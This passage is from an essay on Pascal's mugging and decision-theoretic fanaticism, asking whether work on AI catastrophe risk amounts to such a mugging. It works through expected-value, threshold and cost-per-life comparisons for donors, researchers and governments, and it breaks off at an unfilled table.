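Beckstead and Thomas start their main argument with a dying person who has a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten happy years that works with probability 0.999. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Happy years if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
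|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts them all exchanges a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles must be at least one of reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory favours all the trades, and so prefers any chance above zero of a large enough payoff to any sure good. A timid theory rejects at least one trade however much the devil increases the payoff, even though the probability falls only slightly. A non-transitive theory ranks every ticket above the one before but does not rank the last above the first.

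Someone with non-transitive preferences could have trouble making any final choice. If she prefers each new ticket to the one before it, but also prefers her original ticket to the final one, the devil can charge her a small fee for each trade and repeat the cycle until she runs out of money.

Tail discounting and a ceiling on value both make a theory timid. Beckstead and Thomas make timidity harder to accept with another series of small steps. They start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first step changes the gamble so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100 and 999 lives the other time. This is surely better, since a win will probably save ten times as many people and at worst will save one fewer. Each later step multiplies the larger number by ten again and takes one more life from the smaller. After 1,000 steps, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives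 and otherwise saves nobody. A person who accepts every step has to prefer this to the original gamble, but a timid theory must sometimes refuse such a trade.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) reaches a related result, arguing that nobody can reject fanatical choices in every case while holding that preferences never run in a circle, that any outcome could be better or worse than it is, and that a gamble with better results is better.

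The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), takes the paradox as a reason to set the formal theory aside when values become huge. People made decisions without it for most of history. This lets Pascal refuse the mugger, but it does not tell him how large a value must be before he may stop calculating. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* favors staying almost certain that muggers are lying or mistaken. The post accepts that this would not rule out every long shot. This solution doesn't refute the theorem either, because a person can still ask what she should do if the probabilities really were as the devil stated.

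### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson defends the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. This is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some payoff is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure good. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life or fund research into running human minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson argues that she should fund it even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

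He admits this seems absurd but gives reasons to distrust that reaction. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. These findings show that people handle small probabilities badly, but not that they should act on a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

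A stronger argument does not assume expected value. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, sets it out in general terms, and small numbers make it easier to follow. One option saves one life for certain, and the other has a 10.9% chance of saving ten. On a distant planet that nobody here can affect, no lives will be saved if the gamble here would succeed. Otherwise the planet will save between one and nine lives, and each of these numbers has a 9.9% probability. The totals for both places are:

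| Total lives saved | Probability with the safe option | Probability with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| Each number from 2 to 9 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 10.9% |

The gamble moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it is clearly better for the universe as a whole. If events on a planet we can't affect should make no difference to our choice, the gamble would still be better if the planet didn't exist. The same argument applies to a gamble with a chance of just over one in a trillion of saving a trillion lives. To avoid fanaticism, a person must either let events on the distant planet affect her choice or reject a gamble with better overall odds.

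Kosonen also explains why this isn't conclusive. If the rule about distant planets extends to gambles with infinitely many possible results, it contradicts the rule that better odds make a gamble better. At least one of them must then be false in its general form, which weakens the case for relying on both here.

Fanaticism has other problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if that takes one flip, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. The gamble's expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize it can yield, and the player should want to swap whatever she wins for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory implies that some gamble is better than all its possible outcomes, unless the theory violates another basic principle. They also show that a reckless person who thinks an infinite reward is better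 than a finite one must prefer any chance of the infinite reward to any finite good. Accepting the mugger's offer therefore leads back to Pascal's wager.

Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that if value is unlimited, our evidence may leave the expected value of humanity's future undefined. Someone who relies on expected value alone could then never say that one real option is better than another.

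### Planning for the next mugger

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) asks whether Pascal could protect himself by expecting to make mistakes. In this sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is robbing people who maximize expected value. Each mugger asks the victim to estimate the chance that the mugger is honest, then promises enough happy days to make the offer look good. Pascal decides to choose a plan today and stick to it.

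In a simple model, half of the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the true chance averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Suppose a mugger offers what looks like a 50% profit. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are worth about 0.75 of a wallet, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to accept offers from the muggers who seem least honest, because his low guess is probably too low and makes them promise more.

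Russell's second model uses log odds. Pascal's prior is centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a spread of two orders of magnitude, and his estimates have an error of three orders of magnitude. Russell says Pascal should discount an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225, which means refusing an apparent hundredfold return but accepting a thousandfold one.

That figure seems to contain a slip. It matches a calculation that uses the inverse of the variance where the variance belongs, and so do the other two results he gives for this model. The formulas for a log-normal prior give

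variance = 1/(1/4 + 1/9) ≈ 2.77

median = 10^(−16 + 4 × 4/13) ≈ 10^−14.8

mean = 10^(−14.77 + 2.77 × ln(10)/2) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹²

The median is far below the estimate, but the mean, which determines expected value, is higher, so Pascal should accept even a 50% return. He may have overestimated the chance, but the possibility that he underestimated it by several orders of magnitude matters more.

A narrower prior gives the kind of result Russell described. If its spread is one order of magnitude instead of two, an estimate of 10⁻¹² shrinks by a factor of about 370, so Pascal should refuse the hundredfold return and accept the thousandfold one. However unreliable his estimates are, this one shrinks by a factor of at most about 700, because at worst Pascal would ignore it and use the average of his prior.

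A mugger who knows about the discount can offset it by raising his offer. Russell contrasts him with people who honestly estimate how much good a speculative project would do. They don't choose the payoff to overcome a donor's doubts, so discounting their estimate by a factor of a few hundred could be enough to make the donor prefer malaria nets.

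## Whether work on AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging

Critics often compare AI safety work to Pascal's wager or Pascal's mugging. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* likens concern about AI to an earlier scare over a catastrophe that most physicists thought extremely unlikely but none declared impossible. It raises the question of how probable the destruction of humanity must be before the risk outweighs an activity's benefits.

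A critic can call work on AI risk a case of Pascal's mugging without thinking that the risk is tiny. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, one donor or researcher will almost certainly make no difference to whether it happens, so an advocate who asks her for $10,000 or a career is offering a minute chance of an enormous benefit. If she objects that the chance is too small, the advocate can point to 10¹⁶ future lives, much as the mugger promises more happy days. In a comment on the blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, someone who works in AI safety suggested that the critics' best case is that a typical person's influence is vanishingly small.

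### The reply that the risk is not tiny

Ozy Brennan wrote that post against people who dismiss all work on existential risk as Pascalian. Brennan had been asking people in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody put the chance at 1 in a sextillion and argued that the size of the future made up for it. Brennan's own guess was about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair, and people reason about probabilities like that all the time.

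Others had already made the same reply. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), wrote that he is wary of calling the risk "nonzero" because readers take that to mean very small. He put the risk near 10% over the next hundred years. *Big Bang, Low Bar* set the mugging objection aside because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

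Some skeptics who call work on AI risk Pascalian mean that its advocates act on subjective estimates with no track record. Citing an estimate of 10% doesn't answer this objection, because these skeptics doubt the estimate itself, which may be high only because someone guessed badly.

Yudkowsky, who introduced Pascal's mugging, also rejects defending AI work by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff. He has written that he is usually fine with ignoring a one-time probability of 0.1%, but that 10% is much too high to ignore in a major decision. He thought that anyone who wants to protect humanity's long future should be able to find medium-sized chances of doing so, and therefore doesn't need to chase tiny ones.

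Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of dismissing risks with a story about the physicist Leo Szilard, who was trying to persuade Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Fermi called them a remote possibility, and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky thought that Fermi had no good reason for a figure as low as 10%. He suspected that Fermi would have said 1% or 1 in 10,000 if he had seen Rabi's answer coming, since people who are allowed to ignore small probabilities have a motive to guess low.

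An early defence of AI work on the Effective Altruism Forum assumed a 10% chance that people would create superintelligent AI within a century, and a 30% chance that harder and earlier work could make it safe. Five researchers working for their whole careers would contribute a hundredth of that 30%. Multiplying these figures gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or about 1 in 17,000 for each member. Five people would have increased the field's effort by a fifth, which implies that the field then had the equivalent of about 25 researchers.

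People routinely guard against disasters less likely than an AI catastrophe. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train pilots to land with one engine, and pilots plan for a failure before each take-off. Few people would call these precautions a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers also search for asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity, although the chance of such an impact is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century.

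### God's coin

In April 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong argued that both the critics and their usual opponents were wrong. In its example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for someone's wallet. The intended victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger replies that the number of people whose fates depend on the coin is even larger than the odds against his telling the truth. When the victim calls this a Pascal's mugging, the stranger objects that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

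The victim needs to know how likely paying is to change the result, which is the difference-making probability, p × f. The 50% by itself is no reason to hand over the wallet. If f is tiny, the product is tiny even when p is high, so saying "the risk is 10%" does not by itself answer the Pascal's mugging objection.

Replying that p is high can be enough in a debate about government policy. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that critics often accept that society could greatly reduce the risk if it tried, and doubt only that the risk is large, so a high p answers their objection. The post's author agreed, but had mostly heard the reply given to individuals wondering whether to work on AI safety, who can't take their own influence for granted.

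The author nevertheless thought that an individual's chance is high enough, because anyone reading the post is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Those connections are weak support for the claim. Suppose each of four people has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next, and a persuaded leader has a 1 in 100 chance of making the decision that prevents a catastrophe. The reader's chance is then 1 in a million. If each person has only a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, it is 1 in 10 billion. Lobbyists who want faster AI development are also at least as close to the same leaders. The post shows that the reader is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than the stranger in the alley is to be telling the truth, but almost any real project is also more likely to succeed than that.

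### A person, a programme and a government

Other writers have tried to put a number on one person's contribution. A model on the Effective Altruism Forum assumes that the risk is above 20%, and that a workforce of 100,000 would lower it by 20 percentage points. Each doubling of the workforce contributes equally, about 1.2 points. If N people already work in the field, one more lowers the risk by

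20 points × ln((N + 1)/N) / ln(100,000)

The model used 350 people, which makes this about 1 in 20,000. The field has since grown to about 1,100 people, which lowers the figure to 1 in 63,000.

This figure is easy to overestimate. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* guessed the whole field's chance of averting disaster and divided it by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, and that the next person will probably add less. In the model above, the average for 350 people is about 290 in a million, nearly six times what the next person would add.

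Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used much more skeptical assumptions to decide whether to enter the field after university. He put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and supposed that each doubling of all past research, about 15,000 researcher-years, would remove 5% of the risk. He expected to work for 3.6 years before human-level AI arrives, and to do as much in that time as an average researcher does in 1.7 years. He counted only 30% of the benefit of his work, because someone equally good might take the job if he didn't. These inputs give him roughly a 1 in 50 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

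A reader later told Hazem that the forecasting group's estimate was 25%, not the 0.75% he had attributed to it. With that figure, the chance he calculated rises to about 1 in 1.6 million. He now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply.

A summary of Kosonen's Global Priorities Institute paper on tiny probabilities gives a deliberately low figure for a large programme. If the risk is 0.1% over a century and $1 billion removes a hundredth of it, the programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. A $10,000 donor's proportional share of that chance is 1 in 10 billion. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that small donors should expect at least a proportional share, because funders who choose well pay for the best opportunities first, so later money does less good.

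The table compares these skeptical figures with the forum model's more hopeful ones. In the hopeful column, $1 billion pays for 500 extra researchers for ten years at $200,000 a year each, and a government expands the field to 100,000 people. In the skeptical column, a government removes an assumed tenth of the 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100 that the superforecasters estimated.

| Who acts | Skeptical chance of making the difference | Hopeful chance |
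|---|---|---|
| A donor giving $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 13 million |
| One researcher | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 63,000 |
| A $1 billion programme | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 150 |
| A government | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 13 |

The government's chance is above every threshold philosophers have proposed, even in the skeptical column. The programme's skeptical figure is below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 but just above that of Condorcet, another 18th-century thinker. Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives Condorcet's threshold as 1 in 144,768. The researcher's chance is above it only in the hopeful column, and the donor's is below it in both. Every chance in the table is above Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, so nobody in the table could ignore their chance under that threshold.

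One person's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is usually compared with the chance that voting or wearing a seatbelt makes a difference. In an election with 100 million voters, one vote has between a 1 in 100 million and a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, depending on how close the race is. If a driver's lifetime risk of dying in a crash is 1 in 100, she makes 44,000 trips, and a seatbelt halves the risk, wearing it on one trip has about a 1 in 9 million chance of saving her life. Most people think voting and wearing a seatbelt are sensible, though these chances are no larger than an optimistic estimate of one researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe.

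But voting and fastening a seatbelt take far less time than a career in AI risk. One participant in a forum debate thought that a researcher lowers the risk by about 50 in a million (1 in 20,000) or less, and called it "pretty Pascalian" to spend a career on that. Another replied that nobody would call a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning Pascalian if the tickets were worth more than they cost. The first answered that voting takes very little of a person's time, while a career takes most of it.

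That is a reason to require a larger expected benefit from a career than from a vote, which ordinary expected-value reasoning already does. It could also be a reason to avoid staking everything on one unlikely outcome, as a cautious investor would. But an investor who loses everything bears the loss personally, while someone who cares only about the total good done can rely on other people to work on other problems.

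Votes and seatbelts also differ from AI work in that their probabilities are better known. Statisticians can estimate the chance of a tied election from past elections, and the chance of a car crash from plentiful crash records. A supporter of the one-in-a-million comparison argued that even a far smaller probability isn't Pascalian if solid evidence supports it, such as a well-tested model of asteroid orbits. On this view, the problem with the 1 in 63,000 estimate is that it depends on an invented figure of 20 points, and the right response is to shrink the estimate.

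### Small chances that add up

Any chance looks Pascalian if someone divides the work finely enough. The hopeful researcher's 1 in 63,000 chance, spread over an 80,000-hour career, is about 1 in 5 billion per hour. A person who ignored every chance below one in a million would have no reason to do any particular hour of research, or to fasten her seatbelt on any particular trip.

The same thing can happen when many people act separately. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are five million interceptors, each with a 1 in a million chance of hitting the asteroid. If every operator launches, the chance of at least one hit is over 99%. But if each operator ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, nobody launches and the asteroid hits Earth.

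An operator who expects everyone else to launch has an even better excuse not to. Her interceptor matters only if all the others miss, so her chance of making the difference falls to about 1 in 150 million. Launching can still be worthwhile by ordinary expected-value reasoning, since a 1 in 150 million chance of saving eight billion lives is worth about 53 lives in expectation, and a launch may cost very little.

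Kosonen thinks this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to dismiss AI work because one person is unlikely to make a difference. If the threshold applies to each person separately, it leads to disaster in the asteroid case. If it applies to what people can do together, it no longer counts against AI work, because people working on existential risk plausibly have, as a group, a non-negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe.

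A commenter on the summary of her paper objected that nobody chooses what the whole group does. A donor can give $10,000 or keep it, and if she judges acts by their consequences, she should compare only the consequences of those two options. One answer is that people should follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it. Another is that her choice is evidence about what similar people will choose, so she should consider their choices. Both answers require more than the simple view that an act is right if its own expected consequences are best. The commenter didn't think that view gives the donor any reason to care about the group's chance.

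This objection weakens the case for counting the group's chance, but it doesn't make the individual threshold any better. A donor who judges acts only by their expected consequences has no reason to use a threshold. If she still wants one, she has to apply it to something larger than a single act, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* does with repeated risks. Otherwise she will make the same mistake as the operator who doesn't launch.

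It makes sense, then, to ask what chance everyone who faces the same choice would have together. This separates AI work from the mugging quite well. Even if everyone on Earth took the mugger's gamble once, there would be less than one chance in a million of a single success, and the chance would be lower still if every mugger's honesty depended on the same unlikely fact, such as the existence of magic. Hazem suggests that today's 1,100 people in AI safety may together lower the risk by between 0.03 and 3 percentage points. That is a chance of between 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 33, which is above even Buffon's threshold. (The upper figure requires a total risk of at least 3%, four times the one he used for his own career.)

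AI safety could be one of the causes that fail this test. One LessWrong commenter thought that a researcher is like a voter as long as some organisation has a fairly good chance of making AI safe, but that the effort is a mugging if almost nobody can succeed. A very high p(doom) can therefore make the charge harder to answer. If catastrophe is certain without any safety work and 99.999% likely even after everyone's best efforts, all the work together has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it.

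The result also depends on which people count as facing the same choice. A donor who includes a future government programme with 100,000 researchers calculates a much larger chance than one who includes only current donors, but she has no reason to expect the programme to exist. The group should include only people who are likely to act, and she may be unsure who they are.

### Work that raises the risk

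All the figures above rest on the assumption that safety work helps, or at worst does nothing. Several readers of Hazem's post disagreed. Yudkowsky commented that the difficult part is having a positive effect at all. He thought that even nonsense research does harm because it takes attention from better work, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress give people false hope.

Michael Dickens, another commenter, believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to turn into products, which sped up its development. He thinks people shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why earlier work was harmful and how they will avoid repeating that harm.

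Possible harm is easy to include in the calculation if the sizes of the good and bad effects are known. Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, a fifth less than if each doubling were certain to help. A calculator by the research group Rethink Priorities uses more pessimistic assumptions. According to a commenter, it starts from a 96.4% chance that a small AI safety project has no effect, and a 30% chance that any effect it does have is harmful. The harm then cancels 43% of the expected benefit if good and bad effects are equally large, and all of it if the bad effects are 2.3 times as large.

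Greaves and MacAskill consider a related worry in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Any act, even a shopping trip, changes who is born centuries later, and nobody can predict whether those changes will be good or bad. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out in expectation. Work on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they argue that it would be "overly pessimistic" to say the work is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. This is reasonable for the field as a whole, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether a particular project would do harm. Some people in the field believe that respected projects are raising the risk, though they disagree about which ones.

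Uncertainty about whether a programme helps or harms matters most when the expected value is huge. If a programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 110,000 chance of causing it, the difference is about 1 in 1.1 million. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the programme saves about nine billion lives in expectation. If the two chances are swapped, the result is an expected loss of about nine billion lives. Nobody can estimate either chance to within 10%, so raising the number of lives at stake increases both the possible gain and the possible loss without showing which to expect.

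Ignoring probabilities below a threshold doesn't solve this problem. A researcher who ignores a 1 in 50 million chance of preventing a catastrophe should also ignore a 1 in 50 million chance of causing one. But if a thousand researchers each speed up dangerous AI slightly, their combined effect may be large, just as it may be when they all help. A test that adds up everyone's chances has to include the chances of causing a catastrophe as well as those of preventing one.

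### Arguments that depend on an astronomical future

Greaves and MacAskill also describe a set of assumptions that would make AI work a poor use of money. They suppose that 10¹⁴ people are still to come, that the risk from AI is only 0.001%, and that $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk. The $1 billion would then have a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and the expected cost per life saved would be $100,000, which is more than it costs to save a life with bed nets. They consider this combination unreasonable but accept that others may disagree.

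An advocate could still justify the programme by replacing 10¹⁴ with one of Bostrom's larger figures for future lives. The mugging charge is fair against this kind of argument, because with 10⁵² lives at stake, no plausible evidence about AI or the programme could change the conclusion. Brennan also calls such arguments silly because, at odds like 1 in a sextillion, a person has to consider other possibilities too, such as changing which child a stranger conceives by delaying him on his way home, and nobody knows whether those are more or less likely.

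A high estimate of p weakens the astronomical argument in one respect. One reader of Brennan's post pointed out that its tiny probability may be the chance that humanity has a vast future at all, which falls as the risk of extinction rises. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it would last only nine more full centuries on average. At ten billion lives a century, that is 90 billion lives instead of 10¹⁴. To restore a vast expected future, an advocate has to argue that the risk is high now but will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives the next century or so.

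The case for the $1 billion programme doesn't depend on assuming a vast future. With 90 billion lives at stake, even a skeptical 1 in 100,000 estimate of its chance of success puts the cost at about $1,100 per expected life saved. If the chance were really 1 in 10 billion, the programme would save only nine lives in expectation, and a donor who still recommended it would be relying on the vast future to justify it.

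## How the case fares when only people alive today are counted

An advocate accused of relying on 10¹⁶ future lives can leave them out. Gowers's figure of over eight million expected lives for a 0.1% cut in extinction risk already does so. He did not say what such a cut would cost. If it took $100 billion, the price would be

$100 billion / (0.001 × 8.2 billion) ≈ $12,000 per expected life

A skeptic who thinks the work is ten times less effective estimates a cost of about $120,000, and one who thinks it is a hundred times less effective estimates $1.2 million. Whether any of these costs is worth paying depends on the funder.

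### A government's test and a donor's test

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This is the amount people will pay to avoid small risks of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives that figure for 2025.

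A donor can save a life for far less. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that its top charities save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets). A net costs about $6 to deliver, but preventing one death takes around 900 of them.

| Discount for skepticism | Cost per expected life, worldwide | Cost per expected American life |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | $300,000 |
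| Tenfold | $120,000 | $3 million |
| Hundredfold | $1.2 million | $30 million |

Every worldwide figure is well below the government's threshold of $14.2 million but well above the donor's threshold of $5,500, so the programme passes only the government's test. An agency that counts only the 330 million Americans should still accept the programme after a tenfold discount, but not after a hundredfold one.

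Such an agency can justify spending $100 billion if doing so cuts the risk by about 0.002 percentage points. A donor who could spend the money on malaria nets would need a cut of about 0.2 points, a hundred times as large. Someone whose estimate falls between the two should want her government to fund the programme but still give her own money to nets.

The donor's result depends on the assumed price. The $1 billion programme imagined earlier, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing extinction, would save lives for about $2,400 each in expectation. That is better than nets, but discounting its estimated benefit even threefold would make it worse.

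The comparison is slightly less favourable to AI work when measured in years of life. Health charities of this kind mostly save young children, while a catastrophe would kill people who have about 40 years left on average. At $12,000 per life, AI work would cost $300 per year of life saved, against roughly $100 for the best health charities.

The size of the budget has the opposite effect. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects it to save 86,000 lives. Spending $100 billion, over 200 times as much, would save fewer lives per dollar because the cheapest opportunities would run out. This matters to a government or a very large foundation, but someone giving $10,000 can still save lives at close to today's cost.

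### A cost-benefit argument for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the government's test to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, which is a stricter definition than the forecasting studies use.

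With a world population below nine billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. The package therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, which gives $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount at 7% a year:

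$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes even if later generations count for nothing.

These inputs are mostly conservative. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

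They defend the 0.1 percentage points by imagining a huge set of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, with each possibility occurring as often as the evidence suggests it should. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand, and call this "a low bar". The thought experiment makes the claim clearer but isn't evidence for it.

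The share of risk that the package must remove depends on how large the risk is. Shulman and Thornley combine Toby Ord's estimates for the three dangers into a 17% risk over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. At that level, the package has to remove about 5% of the decade's risk. If the risk is ten times smaller, it has to remove more than half. They also acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may come after this decade.

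Skepticism about the effect can reverse their result fairly easily. Dividing the estimated effect by ten reduces the benefit to $65 billion. Even with the current value of $14.2 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the reduced benefit would be only about $190 billion, less than half the cost.

AI work is a small part of the package. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, mostly for biological defence, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI. On their cautious figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The AI work could therefore be worth funding even if the whole package isn't, but they don't say how much of the 0.1 points comes from AI.

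### The effect of spending

The weakest input in all these calculations is still the effect of spending on risk, which economists have to assume.

Jones also leaves out future generations in his main results. In his baseline, he assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the optimal share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the draws.

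The March 2025 draft seems to contain a mistake here. Ten years of baseline spending lower the risk from 1% to 0.67% and, with GDP at $85,000 per person, cost about $134,000 per person. Jones assumes that people value their lives at $10 million, so a cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 to each of them. The spending therefore comes to about $40 million per expected life saved.

The model appears to count ten years of spending toward reducing the risk but only one year toward the cost. If all ten years count as a cost, optimal spending in the baseline is zero. At the same effectiveness, the risk would have to exceed roughly 2.4% for even the first dollar to be worthwhile. The same correction would lower Jones's simpler figure of 1.8% of GDP about tenfold.

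Jones assumes that spending reduces risk much less effectively than Shulman and Thornley do. They expect $400 billion to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while his baseline implies that the same reduction would cost about $9 trillion. For the whole world's population, that is $1.1 million per expected life saved, close to the figure for the hundredfold discount in the first table.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a benevolent planner facing a 1% risk of doom would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But in their comparison the payment removes the risk completely, so they estimate how much safety is worth but not how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

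*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reports the largest effects. In its model, an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research while AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received in that period, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These reductions are over a hundred times the size of Gowers's, but Gan describes the figures as a scenario built from judgments about risk. The model assumes that knowledge from safety research accumulates and makes later systems less dangerous.

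Other fields have better evidence, such as the randomized trials of malaria nets. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so Shulman and Thornley can calculate that cutting the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. They can therefore justify the pandemic part of their package without forecasting anything unprecedented. Experiments on current AI models are a reason to think safety work has some effect, but the results are consistent with effects on the chance of catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred.

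### Lives that AI might save

Counting only people alive today also affects which safety work looks worthwhile. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligent AI might be able to cure ageing and most diseases. He supposes that success would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. If the only alternative is never building it, launching at once increases life expectancy as long as

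(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, and his fuller models include the option of waiting while safety improves. In these models, the best choice is usually to launch immediately if the initial risk is low and to wait a few years if it is higher. If the risk is extremely high and safety work makes almost no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

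On these assumptions, safety work that delays AI leads to deaths. If AI could have prevented every death during a one-year delay, the delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. To save as many people in expectation, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points. Safety work that causes no delay becomes more valuable, because each person it saves might live another 1,400 years instead of 40.

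### Putting future generations back

Shulman and Thornley leave out the distant future partly because voters would not accept a policy based on it. A government that gave full weight to trillions of possible people could demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A private donor doesn't need voters' approval, so she can include future people if she thinks they matter, though she still has to estimate how many there would be.

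The simplest model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, getting through this century is worth only five centuries of human life, including this one. In this model, reducing this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as reducing it from 2% to 1%, because the more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less of a future to protect.

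Advocates who expect a vast future despite a high current risk have to assume that the danger will soon fall and stay low, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% per century after that. People who reach the safe period can expect 999 more centuries, so getting through this century is worth

1 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 999 ≈ 801 centuries

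At ten billion lives a century, that is about eight trillion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points for $100 billion would then cost about $12 per expected life saved, a thousandth of the cost when only people alive today are counted.

| Assumption about the future | Lives at stake | Cost per expected life | After a tenfold discount | After a hundredfold discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
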